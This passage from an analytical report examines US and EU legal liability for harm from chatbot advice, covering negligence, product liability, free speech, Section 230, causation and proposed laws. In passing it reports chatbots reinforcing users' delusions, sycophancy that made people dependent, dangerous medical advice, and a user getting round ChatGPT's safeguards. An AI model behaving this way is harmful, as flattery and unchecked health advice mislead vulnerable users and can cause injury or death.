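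This defence is weaker once somebody has alerted the company to a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first heard about the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. An urgent order like this does not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty.

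The man must then show that the company was careless. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the company could make its chatbot ask why someone takes a drug before it discusses stopping. This would cost $10 million a year, partly because some users would find the question annoying and leave. It would prevent 20 strokes a year, each causing $1 million in harm. A company that left the question out would be careless, because it would save $10 million while other people suffered $20 million in harm.

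Nobody has real figures like these, and there is no accepted professional standard for chatbots to use instead. Some plaintiffs therefore rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion in which plaintiffs' lawyers say that four of their eight cases include such claims. According to Law360, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing her epilepsy drug. The man could make the same argument, but a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot can practise medicine.

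### Products, services and defects

Under strict product liability, the man would not have to prove carelessness, but he would have to show that the chatbot is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and it is unclear whether they will make an exception for language models. In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

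The most important ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother. Character.AI argued that its app was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She reasoned that even if the characters' remarks had harmed Setzer, he could not have had those conversations without the alleged defects in the app's design. At this early stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective.

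Her ruling also has an important limit for cases about advice. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as treating the app as a product only where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In 1991, two mushroom hunters lost a lawsuit because of a similar distinction. They had relied on an encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court suggested that software which fails to work as intended might be a product.

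The company could say that its chatbot's advice about the blood thinner was also just an idea. The man would reply that his complaint is about the design, which let the chatbot advise him without asking why he took the drug. This reply is open to abuse, since a lawyer can describe almost any wrong sentence as a design flaw. But it has some merit, because a book gives every reader its author's views, whereas the chatbot composed an answer to one man's question, and no author held the view in that answer.

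If the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence. In the California litigation over social media, the court dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claim against every defendant continue (*Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike*, 2024). According to National Law Review, a federal court took another approach and asked whether each feature of a platform was a product, instead of classifying the whole platform.

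Even if ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs have to show that it is defective. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. When plaintiffs rely on the comparison of risks and benefits, they only have to show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states instead make the plaintiff show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

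National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit this analysis, because developers cannot trace a given answer to specific programming. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why these systems choose the words they do. But a plaintiff may not need to explain a particular answer. If one version of a chatbot endorses delusions far more often than another in the same conversations, the comparison shows that a safer design was possible.

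A chatbot has to be compared with a version that existed at the time. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 Turbo both reinforced delusions less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI can say that it did not yet know how to build GPT-5.4 when it released GPT-4o, but GPT-4 Turbo was already available.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The company will point to its notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, and the man will say that the notice did not mention the danger of stopping a particular drug. A warning also helps only people who can check the chatbot's answer.

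### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim in the *Garcia* case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed suits against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that a court order changing its chatbots would violate its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

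Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) argues that her ruling was wrong, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

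The critics have a point, because people read a chatbot's words for the same reasons they read other words, and a government free to censor them could do a lot of damage. But classifying the output as speech would not settle the man's case. A doctor who carelessly tells a patient to stop a drug is also speaking, and the patient can still sue. The chatbot's answer dealt with one person's treatment, so it was closer to the doctor's advice than to a novel or a film. The free-speech defence is probably stronger for a fictional character on Character.AI.

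Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a weaker defence. This 1996 law stops people from suing a website as the publisher of content that somebody else provided. It protects a social network when a user posts dangerous medical advice, for example. But a chatbot writes its own answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not cover content that an AI generates. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had accurately quoted wrong advice from a website, though the man could reply that the chatbot chose the quotation and applied it to him.

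### Causation and the user's own choices

The man must also prove that the advice caused his stroke. He has to show that he would have kept taking the drug if the chatbot had answered properly, and that he would then probably have avoided the stroke. Clinical trials can help with the second point. Suppose that his chance of a stroke during those two weeks was three times as high without the drug as with it. Of every three strokes among men who stopped, one would have happened anyway. If stopping makes the risk *R* times as high, the probability that it caused a given stroke is:

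(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

If a chatbot's advice tripled the risk of a harm (*R* = 3), the probability that the advice caused a claimant's harm is 67%. Civil courts require causation to be more likely than not, so the claimant must show that the advice more than doubled the risk.

Families of people who died by suicide have no comparable figure, because no study has measured how a conversation with a chatbot changes the risk. They must rely on transcripts, medical records and the testimony of people who knew the victim. Someone who claims that a chatbot delayed their care would also need medical evidence that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports one such claim, by Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

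Companies can also blame the user. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death, although there are exceptions, such as when the defendant had taken charge of a patient known to be suicidal. The families' best answer is that a crisis safeguard exists to prevent suicide, so a suicide should not release a company from responsibility for a safeguard that failed.

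OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use by getting round its safeguards. But a company has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and teenagers often break rules. In California, a claimant who was partly at fault usually receives reduced damages rather than nothing. For example, if a jury valued a man's injury at $2 million and held him 30% responsible because he never rang his doctor, he would get $1.4 million.

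People who lose only money have a harder time winning compensation. Strict product liability generally covers physical injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, so it would not help a tenant who gave up a valid defence or a saver who was given the wrong ISA limit. Courts also recognise fewer duties of care over purely financial losses. Jake Moffatt could rely on such a duty because he was buying a ticket from the airline whose chatbot misled him, whereas the saver was not buying an ISA from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

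### What courts have decided so far

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several suits, including *Garcia* (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The Florida court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. Conway had already refused to let the company appeal early, so no higher court reviewed her rulings on products and speech. Other judges are not bound by those rulings but may find them persuasive.

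The *Garcia* ruling also let the claims against Google continue. Google employees had allegedly warned in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, before the engineers who built the model left to found Character.AI. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* says Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The blog notes that she could not yet consider what Google had done to correct the problem. If other courts follow her, a large company could be liable for helping a smaller one with a product that the large company had decided was too risky to release.

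In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal lawsuit against OpenAI over the murder-suicide in which Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother died, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. Soelberg's estate brought the case, and OpenAI argued that it was too similar to one his mother's estate is pursuing in a California state court. Seeborg did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

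His reasons show how the two claims could end differently. A jury might find that ChatGPT's design caused Soelberg's suicide but not his mother's killing, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about only one of these risks, which would affect whether it should have given a warning.

Most of the other cases are in San Francisco. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order of 3 February, approved the coordination of 12 suits from across California. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father and the bank representing Soelberg's mother opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for it allege that several features of ChatGPT, including its memory, human-like manner and sycophancy, made people dependent on it. Coordination means that courts don't have to decide the same points repeatedly, but the order also paused the cases until a new judge could take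 over.

By July there were about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026), which reports that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and warned them to work together without undue delay (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The San Francisco Focal counted 33 suits on 1 December and described the dispute over products and services as still open.

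### The attorneys general's suits

State attorneys general can avoid many of these problems by using consumer protection law. They have to prove only that OpenAI misled the public or treated it unfairly, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Their claims also do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) describes chatbots as providing "an online service".

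In a complaint filed on 1 June, Florida contrasts OpenAI's marketing with ChatGPT's alleged failures. The state cites reassurances to parents, social media posts about managing health care, and Altman's promise of a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and says the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable and to treat ChatGPT as a public nuisance, a claim governments more often bring over things like pollution.

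On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states use the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice, so these suits involve more of the uses this report covers than the families' suits do. Texas has since sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

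The states still have to identify misleading statements. A court may decide that no sensible person would take "Ph.D. level experts" literally. Florida supports its argument about reliability with a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, which is poor evidence about medical advice. A specific claim that teenagers can safely use ChatGPT would be easier to test against what OpenAI knew.

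The theory could also discourage companies from being open. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints use OpenAI's own admissions about an incident with its AI agents. If a company's disclosures mainly help people sue it, its lawyers will advise it to disclose less. Researchers depend on those disclosures for most of what they know about users in crisis. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every large company to make disclosures.

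### When the threat of lawsuits is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of lawsuits gives people enough reason to be careful and when the government should set safety rules in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risks, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

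Companies should be liable partly because they know more than regulators about how their chatbots are used. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT and test a change within days, while a regulator would have to ask for the data. Having to pay for injuries gives the company a reason to use what it knows. It may also give the company a reason not to look too closely, because evidence that it knew about a danger helps plaintiffs. The law weakens that second incentive by also holding companies responsible for dangers they should have known about.

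Companies differ in how much they could pay in damages. OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint, so it could pay a thousand awards of $10 million each, or $10 billion in all. A small companion app might be worth $5 million. Its owners can lose no more than that however many people the app injures, so the threat of damages above $5 million gives them no extra reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge more for a dangerous app or refuse to cover it.

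The weakest part of the case for relying on liability is the assumption that victims will sue. Shavell observed that they often do not when the harm is spread over many people, appears long afterwards or is hard to trace to its source. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice can have all of these features. In the blood thinner example, asking the question that would prevent 20 strokes costs the company $10 million a year. If every victim wins $1 million, leaving the question out costs $20 million, so the company adds it. If only one in five wins, the expected bill is $4 million, and the company saves $6 million by leaving the question out.

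A court could correct this by multiplying each award by five, and punitive damages can have roughly that effect. But nobody knows how many victims fail to sue, and courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Bad publicity also adds some pressure. OpenAI announced new safeguards in the month that Raine's parents sued. This suggests that a lawsuit over one death can change a product for everyone, although the company may already have been planning the changes.

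Liability is in one respect cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an injury, whereas a regulator must examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. But each lawsuit is expensive. The plaintiffs in San Francisco expect to go through terabytes of data and question many experts. The expense may be worthwhile when someone has died, but no lawyer would take on that much work over an £80 tax bill.

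On these four measures, liability works best against a rich company when a transcript connects its chatbot with a serious injury, and worst for missing advice, small financial losses and apps whose owners could go bankrupt. Shavell concluded that societies should generally use both liability and safety regulation. For chatbots, this supports minimum safety tests even if courts side with the families.

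Too much liability would also do harm. OpenAI earns nothing extra when ChatGPT persuades someone with a blood clot to go to hospital. If it had to pay for every injury that followed a wrong answer, it might stop answering health questions, even if its answers did more good than harm overall. A doctor is liable for careless advice, not for every mistake, and it is hard to see why a chatbot's maker should face a stricter rule for individual answers. Liability for a badly designed system is easier to justify, because a court weighs the design's benefits as well as its risks.

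### Proposals to change the law

Several proposals would settle by statute whether AI systems are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products throughout the United States. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

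The People-First Chatbot bill, a model for state legislatures, would set liability standards and require safeguards against chatbots falsely presenting themselves as qualified to give medical, legal or financial advice. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, wrote it with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC compares a harmful chatbot with a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. Legislators in several states have introduced the bill.

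Comparing a chatbot to a product such as an airbag is fair for features like memory or flattery, which the company chose and can change, but it works less well for a single wrong answer. Engineers can agree on whether an airbag worked, but doctors may disagree about what a chatbot should have told a patient. Calling chatbots products would therefore remove one of the companies' defences, but courts would still have to decide how good the advice must be. Companies could also still argue that the advice is protected by the First Amendment, which Congress and the states cannot override.

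Other proposals would protect companies. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over mistakes made by AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. This makes some sense, because a professional can check the output and remains liable to the client. The same protection would be much harder to justify in the case of the man with the blood thinner, who had nobody to check the answer. Utah's safe harbour, which covers chatbots that talk to patients directly, leaves those patients free to sue.

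A safe harbour against injury claims could encourage testing if companies had to test their chatbots to qualify. But Shavell warned that a company has no reason to do more than the rules require if obeying them always protects it from liability. This would be a serious weakness for chatbots, because no list of tests covers every dangerous conversation. Under a better version, courts would presume that a company took reasonable care if it passed independent tests, but the victim could rebut this by showing that the company knew about a danger the tests had missed.

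The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for purely financial losses such as a missed tax allowance.

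The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. These rules could help the man with the blood thinner a good deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about how its chatbot behaves.

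He might still lose, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied a similar idea to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker will surely cite that case, and the man's lawyers will have to persuade the court that software that writes advice for one patient differs from a newspaper column.
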